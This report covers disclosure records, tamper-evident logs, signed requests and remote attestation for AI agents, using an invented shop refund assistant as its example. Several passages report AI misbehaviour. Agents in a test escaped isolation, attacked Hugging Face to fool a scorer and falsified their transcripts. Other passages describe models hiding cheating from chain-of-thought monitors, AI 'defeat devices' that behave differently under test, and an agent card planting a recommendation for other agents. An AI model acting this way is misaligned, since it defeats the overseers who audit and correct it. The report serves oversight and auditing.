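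Few companies publish these cards so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. They classed 282 as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious after two people had read them all. The malicious card included a message to other agents that its cryptocurrency agent "should be the top recommendation". A company can sign its card to help show who published it and that nobody has altered it, but a signed card can still contain false claims.

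Other proposals borrow from Android, where each app comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it may use. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes manifests for agent skills, with permissions for scheduled jobs, sub-agents and changes to the agent's own policies. A template in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an MCP server's permissions an expiry time and a publisher's signature, but it is only an illustration. *AgentBound* (2025) generates manifests for MCP servers automatically, and 28 of 48 were identical to manifests that people had written. It also found that Android's own permission list fits agents poorly. Some servers seemed to need a phone's camera or text messages, when they actually held something much broader, the right to run commands on a computer with a phone attached. (*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which a website publishes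 what visiting agents may do there.)

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives the most complete proposal, with fifteen mandatory fields. It separates the sandbox, which limits what a program can technically reach, from the permission rules, which determine what it may do there without asking. Either can fail while the other works, so a company that reports a single "security layer" hides which failures its system is exposed to. Three of the fields record, for each run, the settings at the start, any important changes along the way and the settings at the end. In the paper's worked example, based on the documentation for Claude Code, the product produces none of these three records in the required form.

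| Format | Guardrails | Access privileges | Autonomous functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Safeguards and test results, often for the model alone | Not those of a particular customer's system | Tests for dangerous autonomy |
| MCP tool description | None | The tool's operations, without the rights of its login | None |
| Agent2Agent card | None | How callers sign in, but not what the agent can reach | None |
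| Manifest in *SkillGuard* | A protection level for each permission | The permissions a skill may need | Scheduled jobs, sub-agents, policy changes |
| Template in *Clawed and Dangerous* | None | Operations, permissions and expiry | None |
| Specification by Gertler and colleagues | Approval rules and output checks | Tools and sandbox limits, with no field for credentials | Stopping rules, time limits and changeable parts, with no field for what starts a run |

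### What 30 developers disclosed

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the most detailed survey of what companies publish about their agents. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. The chosen agents can do many kinds of work with little supervision, are available to the public, and have either a large audience or a major developer. The refund assistant would not qualify because it does only one job.

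The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but ran no experiments. Seven annotators each handled certain fields for every agent, so that the same person's standard applied to a given field throughout. A second person reviewed each entry, and the annotators settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They then used GPT-5.2 with web search to look for mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand. In December 2025 they sent the drafts to the companies and gave them four weeks to correct them. About 23% replied, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

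| What the researchers found documented | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a process for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Nine agents had no documented guardrails. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety. So 56% of the safety entries were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. Agents for businesses had the largest share of empty safety entries (66%) and chat products the smallest (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one each.

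Some of the low counts may still be too high. The index lists four agents with their own system cards, but one of its case studies includes only two, and the entry for Claude Code refers readers to the card for a model, Opus 4.5. The index documents third-party testing in three cases and has no information for 23, which leaves four unexplained. HubSpot's agents may be one of these four cases, because HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system but publishes neither the method nor the results.

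The method cannot show what companies do in private. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found no public information and reserved "None" for confirmed absences, so a company marked "None found" may still have done thorough internal testing. A completed field shows only that the company described a guardrail. The researchers also relied on documents in English and Mandarin. For platforms on which customers build agents, they described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up.

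Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) covered 67 agents in *The AI Agent Index* a year before the second index, with 33 fields for each. They found a formal safety policy for 13 agents (19.4%), internal safety evaluations for five (7.5%) and external ones for six (9%), although 70.1% had released documentation. The share with published internal safety results was higher in the second index, at five of 30, but this is weak evidence of progress because the second index favoured large companies, which publish more, and kept only nine fields unchanged.

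In July 2026, the AI Agent Index's website still presented its December 2025 data. Its *Further Details* reports that developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the agent ecosystem as generally lacking transparency.

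### Lessons from Android's permission screens

Until 2015, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, and users had to accept them all or go without the app. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the permissions that 940 apps requested with the functions their code used. About a third of the apps requested more than they needed. Many developers seemed to be trying to request only what they needed but failing because Google's documentation was incomplete.

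In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues then studied Android users who saw those lists. They surveyed 308 online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Google later changed Android so that apps ask for sensitive permissions when they first need them.

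The shop's employee saw a similar screen when she connected the mailbox, and there is little reason to think she read it more carefully. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends declared permissions for agents too, but predicts that approval fatigue and overly broad grants will return. It advises making permissions specific, understandable and tied to observable behaviour.

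The 2011 study is more encouraging. Hardly any user could have found the excess permissions, but a few researchers with a program found them in hundreds of apps, because every app listed its permissions in the same format. Android also enforced these lists, called manifests, by refusing an app any permission that its manifest left out. An agent's manifest deserves the same trust only if software enforces it.

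### The case for publishing

An argument for public disclosure has to establish five things:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends on its guardrails, access privileges and autonomous functions.
2. People outside the company bear some of that harm.
3. They cannot learn these facts unless the company discloses them.
4. If the company published them, somebody could use them to reduce the harm.
5. The reduction would be worth more than publication costs.

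The first two are easy to accept. An assistant that can read the whole mailbox can leak the emails of people who never asked for a refund. The index supports the third, since its seven researchers also wrote to the companies and still had to leave 227 fields empty. A customer could discover a few facts by trial and error, but probably not what a token gives access to.

A disclosure record can help people who never open it, as long as an insurer, a journalist or a business buyer does. This matters because one objection to the fourth premise is that nobody reads disclosures, and the Android survey supports that objection if the intended reader is the ordinary customer. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked for agent cards that include an autonomy level and evidence of least privilege. Executives would use the cards to see who owns an agent and how risky it is, and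 security staff would use the technical details to limit the damage it could do. The greater danger may be that companies fill in the form but disclose little useful information. Casper and colleagues worried about perfunctory, selective disclosure, which was one reason they did not score developers.

The first of two objections to the fifth premise is that disclosure helps attackers. Staufer and colleagues reply that they repeated only public information about major products and revealed no new vulnerabilities. A company that publishes its settings for the first time can't give that answer. A better reply comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who argued in 1975 that the security of a design should not depend on keeping it secret. Ordinary code that holds every unapproved payment above 200 euros will still hold them after a fraudster learns the limit.

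That reply answers only part of the objection. A fraudster who knows the limit can stay just below it from the first day, without spending money and time to find it. Secrecy matters even more for the email filter. An attacker who knows the product, version and threshold may be able to get a copy and privately test thousands of emails on it until one passes. So the objection justifies withholding thresholds and test attacks, but it hardly justifies withholding the fact that a filter exists or that the assistant can read a customer's emails.

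The other objection is that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues accept that describing the software around a model can expose design choices that a company regards as proprietary. This is a fair concern for the instructions and the loop software, which may have taken months to tune. It is much weaker for access privileges, because a competitor gains little by learning that a refund assistant can look up orders.

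### Different records for different readers

Both objections are much weaker if the company shows different readers different amounts. Gertler and colleagues propose that public records omit source code and private prompts, while authorised verifiers can get the underlying files. A middle level could serve business customers and partners, who need more detail than the public and can sign a confidentiality agreement. The shop is a business customer of the firm that built the refund assistant, and the payment service is a partner of the shop. The shop's shoppers belong with the public, because anyone can become one by buying something.

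The drawback of this arrangement is that the public has to trust the people who see the confidential part. The shop could also rewrite that part after an incident. To make such changes detectable, it can publish a hash of the full record, a short code computed from the record that in practice changes whenever the record does. An auditor who later receives the record can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The record should contain a long random number, because otherwise someone who guessed everything except the refund limit could find the limit by trying different values until the hash matched.

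No law that Gertler and colleagues examined prescribes a common record of this kind. The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation and automatic event logs for high-risk systems, and laws in Colorado, South Korea and California impose other documentation or reporting duties. Gertler and colleagues expect benchmark leaderboards and large buyers to put pressure on developers by requiring disclosure. They also recommend generating the record from the live settings where possible, because a manually updated document soon goes out of date.

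### A full record for the refund assistant

The invented record below combines the shop's earlier statements. Each reader also sees the columns to the left of their own.

| Item | Public | Business partners | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An AI system handles refund emails; the head of customer service answers for it | The firm that built it, the model and the model's developer | Exact model release, instructions and loop software |
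| Tools | Order lookup, mailbox search, replies, refunds | The supplier of each tool | Descriptions and argument formats |
| Large transfers | Above a set total per order, an employee decides; a request lapses after three working days without an answer | The rule covers refunds, gift cards and store credit; if the check fails, the payment waits | The 200-euro limit, version 4 of the rule, its owner and its code |
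| Filters | Software screens incoming email and removes personal data from payment notes; customers whose email gets no answer can phone | The email filter wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless emails; seven of 2,600 attack emails got through | Version 12, threshold 0.7, the test emails and the testers' access |
| Mailbox access | Emails in the refunds folder from the past 12 months | One token can search and read; a separate one can only send replies | Each token's scopes, duration, delegation and revocation |
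| Order access | It can read orders but cannot change them | The order details it receives | The login's rights in the database |
| Payment access | It can return money only to the original buyer | A cap of 5,000 euros a day; a new key each morning | The key's full rights and the results of revocation tests |
| Combined access | The shop knows of no route to other accounts | Date of the last check | The graph of rights, with proof that the administration panel now uses another recovery address |
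| Starting and continuing | Every new email in the folder starts it, day or night | At most five runs per order per day | At most 10 steps per email, with test results |
| Work without a person | It sends replies and pays smaller refunds; customers can ask an employee to look again | In November 2026, employees refused 9 of 140 requests for approval | They refused 16 of 20 false requests that the shop had planted |
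| Changes | It cannot change its own rules or start other agents | The shop announces new tools and wider access in advance | Every change, with its date and the name of whoever approved it |
| Stopping | The refunds team can stop it within a minute | Payments already submitted still go through | Measured stop times |
| Logs and incidents | The shop keeps logs for a year and publishes serious incidents | Incidents that affected the partner | The logs and all incident reports |
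| Validity | Dated 1 December 2026; expires on 1 March 2027 or after any change to the system | Notice when it expires early | The file behind the published hash |

Auditors can use their column to check the public one. If the database login has permission to edit orders, the public statement that the assistant cannot change them is false, even if the assistant has never changed one.

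## Logs: the record of what the system did

The disclosure record describes how the shop has set up its assistant. An auditor who wants to know what the assistant did on a particular night needs its log, the record that software writes as events happen. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, points out that a least-privilege policy does not prove an agent had least privilege when something went wrong.

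### What an entry has to contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct an action from the log without asking anyone at the shop. This invented entry covers the 640-euro refund for the espresso machine:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and position | 2 December 2026, 09:12:41; entry 48,213; run 7,702, step 5 |
| Agent | The refund assistant, in the configuration of 1 December 2026, on the shop's second server |
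| Authority | The refunds team, through the assistant's own account and that morning's payment key |
| Input | The customer's email of 02:14 and the order as the database returned it, with a hash of each |
| Tool call | Refund 640.00 euros on order 31877 to the original card |
| Guardrail decision | Version 4 of the 200-euro rule held the call at 02:15 and released it at 09:12 |
| Approval | Employee 14, at 09:12:38, with the email, the order and earlier refunds on screen |
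| Result | The payment service accepted the refund and returned a reference number |

Bhushan (2026) recommends in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that logs distinguish the person, the agent and the running program, which is impossible if they share a login. An instruction planted in the input may have caused the call, so Goli wants a record of where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it and whether it influenced a decision.

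The hold and the approval also have their own entries, with the same run number. The software should write one more entry just before it sends the payment. Otherwise, a crash just after sending could leave the payment out of the shop's log.

Logs should also record refused calls. If the assistant requests a refund of 640 euros, is refused, and then tries four refunds of 160 euros, an auditor who sees only completed payments would miss the attempt to get around the limit.

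### The model's account of its reasons

Before they act, many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. If the shop keeps this text, it should store it apart from the record of actions. The payment service can confirm that a refund happened, but no outside source can confirm why the model asked for it, so a line such as "the photo shows a crack" proves only that the model wrote those words.

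*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how completely models' written reasoning explains their answers. The researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, though both models are now old. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught misbehaviour more reliably when it could read the model's reasoning than when it had only actions and final answers.

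A chain of thought that mentions a bad motive is useful evidence of one, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model had none. Training can make that second kind of evidence weaker still. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. An auditor should therefore ask the developer whether it trained the model on the content of its reasoning. The shop, which rents its model, may get only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary can introduce errors.

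### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can usually edit it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes the difficulty this causes when a regulator asks, six months later, for proof that nobody has changed the log. A hash chain makes changes detectable. If *e*ₖ is the *k*th entry and *H* is the hash function, then the *k*th link is

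*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

In the shop it would work like this:

1. The software computes a hash of the first entry.
2. It hashes each new entry together with the previous hash.
3. Every night, the shop sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the payment service.
4. An auditor later recomputes the chain and compares the result with the hash that the payment service kept.

If somebody changes 640 euros to 64 in entry 48,213, that entry's hash changes and so does every later one. That person can recompute all of them in seconds, but cannot change the hash the payment service already holds. Without the third step, sending a hash to the payment service each night, the chain would therefore offer little protection against the shop itself. Even with that step, somebody can rewrite the day's entries until the shop sends that night's hash.

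A hash chain is inefficient for checking a single entry. To connect an early entry to the latest hash, the auditor needs every later entry. In a log of a million entries, the auditor could have to compute nearly a million hashes, and would also receive the details of many unrelated customers.

Ralph Merkle's hash tree, from 1979, solves this problem. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. The shop sends the root to the outsider. With eight entries, the shop can prove that the third is in the log by giving the auditor that entry and three hashes:

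1. She hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. She combines that result with the hash for entries 1 and 2.
3. She combines that result with the hash for entries 5 to 8, and compares the outcome with the root.

A proof needs one hash from the shop for each level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach built such a log for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their proof for one event among 80 million took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

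A similar short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose falsely issued website certificates.

### What an intact log leaves open

An intact hash tree does not prove that the software logged everything. If the gift-card tool never writes to the log, every proof still succeeds. To find missing entries, an auditor has to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. For refunds, she can check the payment service's list against the shop's entries one by one. Mailbox searches are harder to check, because she would need an access record from the email provider.

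An entry may also have been false from the start. A faulty program could write "approved by employee 14" without showing the request to anyone, and the tree would preserve the false entry. The approval system should therefore write its own entry, from an account that the assistant cannot use.

A dishonest shop could also keep two logs and send the root of one to the payment service and the root of the other to the auditor. Each log would pass every check, so the payment service and the auditor would discover the trick only by comparing roots.

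### Agent identifiers and signed requests

The payment service's list is more useful if it shows which agent requested each refund. It can do this with an agent identifier, which is a name or number for one deployed system. The model's name would not identify the agent, because other firms use the same model. Anyone can copy an identifier into a request, so the sender also has to prove that it is entitled to use it.

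RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, defines a way to sign web requests. Signing uses a pair of keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but not create one. For the 64-euro kettle refund, the steps would be:

1. The shop registers the assistant's identifier and public key with the payment service.
2. The loop software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover, such as the web address, the time and a hash of the body, which contains the amount.
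3. It puts those parts into a text with a fixed format and signs the text with the private key.
4. It sends the request with two extra headers, one for the list of parts and the key's identifier, the other for the signature.
5. The payment service rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key.

If the list in the second step leaves out the hash of the body, someone who intercepts the request can change 64 euros to 640 without invalidating the signature. The time and a number that the sender uses only once together let the payment service reject a copy of an old request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests under this standard.

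A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request, but not that an employee approved the refund or that the customer's claim was honest. A planted instruction can also lead to a properly signed request. Bhushan recommends keeping long-lived secrets away from the model and having a separate gateway add short-lived credentials after a policy check succeeds. The same gateway could hold the signing key.

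### Logging duties and privacy in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help deployers monitor its operation. Help Net Security notes that the Act prescribes no format or list of fields for most systems. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 without a hash chain, and possibly without recording who approved each payment.

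Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logging duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop also used it to assess customers' creditworthiness.

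The six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular law on personal data, provides otherwise, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of Article 19. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The kettle email contains a name, an address and perhaps a photo of the customer's kitchen. A log that copies every email in full holds the same personal data as the mailbox and would be just as valuable to a thief.

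Deleting an old email from a hash chain would break the chain. The shop can avoid this by storing emails separately and logging only a hash computed from each email and a long random number. When the retention period ends, it deletes the email and the random number. The chain stays intact, and the remaining hash does not reveal the email's text.

But an auditor can then no longer check whether the filter should have blocked that email. The shop might keep email texts for six months, and amounts, approvals and rule versions for a year. If a fraud were discovered in the eighth month, an auditor could still see who approved the payments but not what the fraudster wrote. Some such loss is unavoidable, so the disclosure record should state how long each kind of data is kept.

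### How many organisations can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 84% of organisations claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems. The share was 49% when the question was whether they could see and audit every action their agents take. In the same survey, 70% reported that AI now decides and acts alone in cases where, a year earlier, a person had to approve.

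The security company Illumio published the survey, which covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. Illumio sells tools for separating parts of a network from one another, so it benefits if companies believe they need tighter limits on what AI can reach. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) does not give the survey's fieldwork firm, dates or sampling method, so it is unclear which organisations the respondents represent.

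The organisations in the 70% figure have dropped some approvals in the past year, but they may still require approval for large payments. The 49% figure is a self-assessment, and the real share could well be lower, because few managers are likely to have tested it by picking an action at random and trying to reconstruct it. Another 24% reported that AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action, but an organisation that cannot trace every action may not know about every unauthorised one.

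### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a test program through a specified flaw, but many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose hacking filters OpenAI had turned off for the test.

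When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the model behind the attack as unknown. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack four days later, according to Goli. The detailed log of actions had not been enough to identify who was responsible. Commercial models' guardrails also made the analysis harder by blocking requests that contained the attack commands, so Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model on its own computers.

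OpenAI then let two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and chain of thought. From these, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

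The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

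The chains of thought changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions, in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's explanation seems better, and it doesn't rest only on what the agents wrote. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

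The transcripts were not fully reliable even as a record of actions. Some agents had learned to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another. The investigators found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The known cases were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the software wrote them. Records outside the agents' control offered a better check, and Hugging Face compared the agents' actions with its own platform logs.

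Names on the board were easy to copy. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from the same key as an earlier one, but nothing tied that key to a particular agent. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy of the board, agents had administrator rights on the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way but cannot rule it out. METR also could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, which may mean that the agents rarely considered it or rarely wrote it down.

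The investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was deceptive. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

Before any of this, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. Someone also needs to read the shop's log, so its disclosure record should name the person who receives alerts and state how soon they must respond.

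## Proof that the disclosed configuration is the one running

Every entry in the shop's log names the configuration of 1 December 2026, which outside testers examined and the disclosure record describes. But the shop's own software writes that name, and would keep writing it even if somebody loosened the email filter. An auditor may therefore test one configuration while customers get another, because the settings have drifted or because the company intends it.

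Volkswagen deliberately sold diesel cars in the US, for model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 cars had the software, and Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

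The law calls such software a defeat device, and Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI. An AI system has a defeat device if its behaviour changes with some feature of its input that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the change improves the test result, and nobody has declared it. In April 2025, for example, Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick.

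Comparing the two model files would have exposed Meta's substitution, but a similar comparison would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in emissions by measuring them on the road. Ferrara argues that a model can also learn during training to recognise tests, without anyone building in a detector. The tested and deployed files would then be identical, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule this out. Proving which configuration is running protects against substitution and drift, but finding a hidden detector requires code review and checks on real traffic.

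### Settings that change behaviour while the model stays the same

Drift can happen without bad intent, and the model's own developer can cause it. In March and April 2026, some users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and led to odd tool choices. Anthropic had also added an instruction to keep answers short, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop because of it.

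None of this affected the API through which other companies use the same models, so an auditor who tested the models there would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first either, partly because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

The software that runs a model can also make its responses worse. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison reports that a faulty upgrade degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's responses for 56.5 hours.

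In the refund assistant, someone could change any of these settings without replacing the model:

| Setting | Possible effect of a change |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A request for shorter replies leaves customers without a reason for a refusal |
| Reasoning effort | The assistant misses a contradiction between the email and the order |
| Memory of earlier steps | It forgets that it has already offered store credit |
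| Sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words | The same email gets a refund on one try and a refusal on the next |
| Maximum length of a reply | A tool call breaks off halfway |
| Numerical precision of the model's calculations | A cheaper, compressed copy makes more mistakes |
| Tool descriptions | The model picks the gift-card tool where it used to pick a refund |
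| Filter threshold | More attack emails get through |
| Scopes of a token | The assistant can read mail that it could not read before |

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or alter. A program running in one is often called an enclave. Remote attestation lets someone far away check which program is running in the environment.

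Suppose the shop moves its loop software into an enclave, and the payment service wants to check what is running there. The procedure has six steps:

1. The shop publishes the program *f*, and the payment service computes its hash.
2. The platform loads *f* into isolated memory and computes the hash itself. This value, *m*, is the measurement.
3. The program receives an input *x*, such as the kettle email, and may also receive a secret input *s*. It produces the output *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
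4. The program computes a commitment to the input and output, *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*), where *H* is the hash function.
5. The platform puts *m* and *d* into a document and signs it with a key that the shop cannot extract.
6. The payment service checks the signature against the platform's published certificate, compares *m* with its own hash of *f*, and recomputes *d* from the email and the output.

If the shop changes one character of the program, *m* changes, and if somebody alters the output afterwards, *d* no longer matches. The payment service should include a new random number in each input so that the shop cannot reuse last month's document. The measurement does not cover the secret input, so the public code has to limit what that input can do.

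### Proof that a guardrail ran

Users of an online agent usually have to take the developer's word that it has a guardrail. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) replace that trust with attestation while keeping the developer's agent private. Their public program contains the guardrail and passes every input, tool call and output through it. The program then takes the agent, including its confidential instructions, as secret input.

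They built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with GPT-5.1 as the model. One guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, and another used Loki, a tool that checks factual claims through web searches. The researchers then simulated three kinds of tampering, and verification detected every attempt:

| Tampering | Detected | How |
|---|---|---|
| A changed line in the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 | The measurement did not match |
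| A changed byte in the attestation | 100 of 100 | The signature was invalid |
| A changed response | 100 of 100 | The commitment did not match |

These results mainly confirm that the software has no obvious mistakes, since hashes and signatures should catch every such change.

Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The hourly price was 18.5 times as high, because the whole guardrail program and its operating system have to fit in the enclave's memory, which requires a larger machine. The increase is less alarming in dollars, from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or from about $7.50 to $138 a month.

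The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items in the test, and 41% of its alarms were false. A user could therefore receive a valid proof with an unsafe response that the guardrail missed. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test attacks on a private copy until one works. Proof-of-guardrail can establish that a guardrail runs but not how well it works, and Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise it as proof of safety.

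The prototype's design further limits what the proof shows. Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, on the commercial service OpenRouter, so the attestation showed that the program requested a verdict but not which model produced it. In the version for chat apps, the commitment covered the response but not the question, so a developer could present a genuine proof for the answer to a different question. The agent must also be unable to run commands inside the enclave, because it could use them to bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest limiting the developer's secret input to text that the enclave cannot execute.

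Anyone who accepts an attestation also trusts the company behind the platform, in this case Amazon. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to a machine extracted attestation keys, which undermined protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Intel responds in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to prevent such physical attacks. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to forge valid attestation reports on an early generation of AMD's protected chips.

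Physical access matters here because the machine's owner may have a reason to cheat. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or the shop's back room. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a signed statement from the cloud provider that the machine is in its data centre. Until such statements are common, an auditor should give more weight to an attestation from a service run by a large cloud provider than to one from a machine the shop owns.

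### Proof of which model answers

A customer may also want to know that the model answering her is the one that passed an audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for this. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, so neither has to show them to the other. The enclave runs the auditor's tests and signs a document that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. This document goes into a public log. The enclave that serves customers loads a model only if its hash matches one in the log, and attests each response.

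The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It produced 1.8 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Using ordinary processors raised the price per token 21.7 times, and the enclave then more than doubled that price, so 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Under the protocol, a company can audit the compressed copy and deploy the full model, so the published score may come from a system that behaves somewhat differently from the deployed one.

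Newer hardware removes most of the slowdown when the system is well configured. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that such a system loses about 1% to 3% of its throughput when the protection is on, compared with 30% to 40% for standard software. The tests included a model with 229 billion parameters on four and eight GPUs. They used a single computer, so the slowdown for models spread over several computers is less clear. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

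With zero-knowledge proofs, the customer doesn't have to trust a hardware maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. For each response, the developer produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced the output from the given input. The customer can check the proof without learning the weights. To prove a test score, the developer has to prove every answer that counts towards it.

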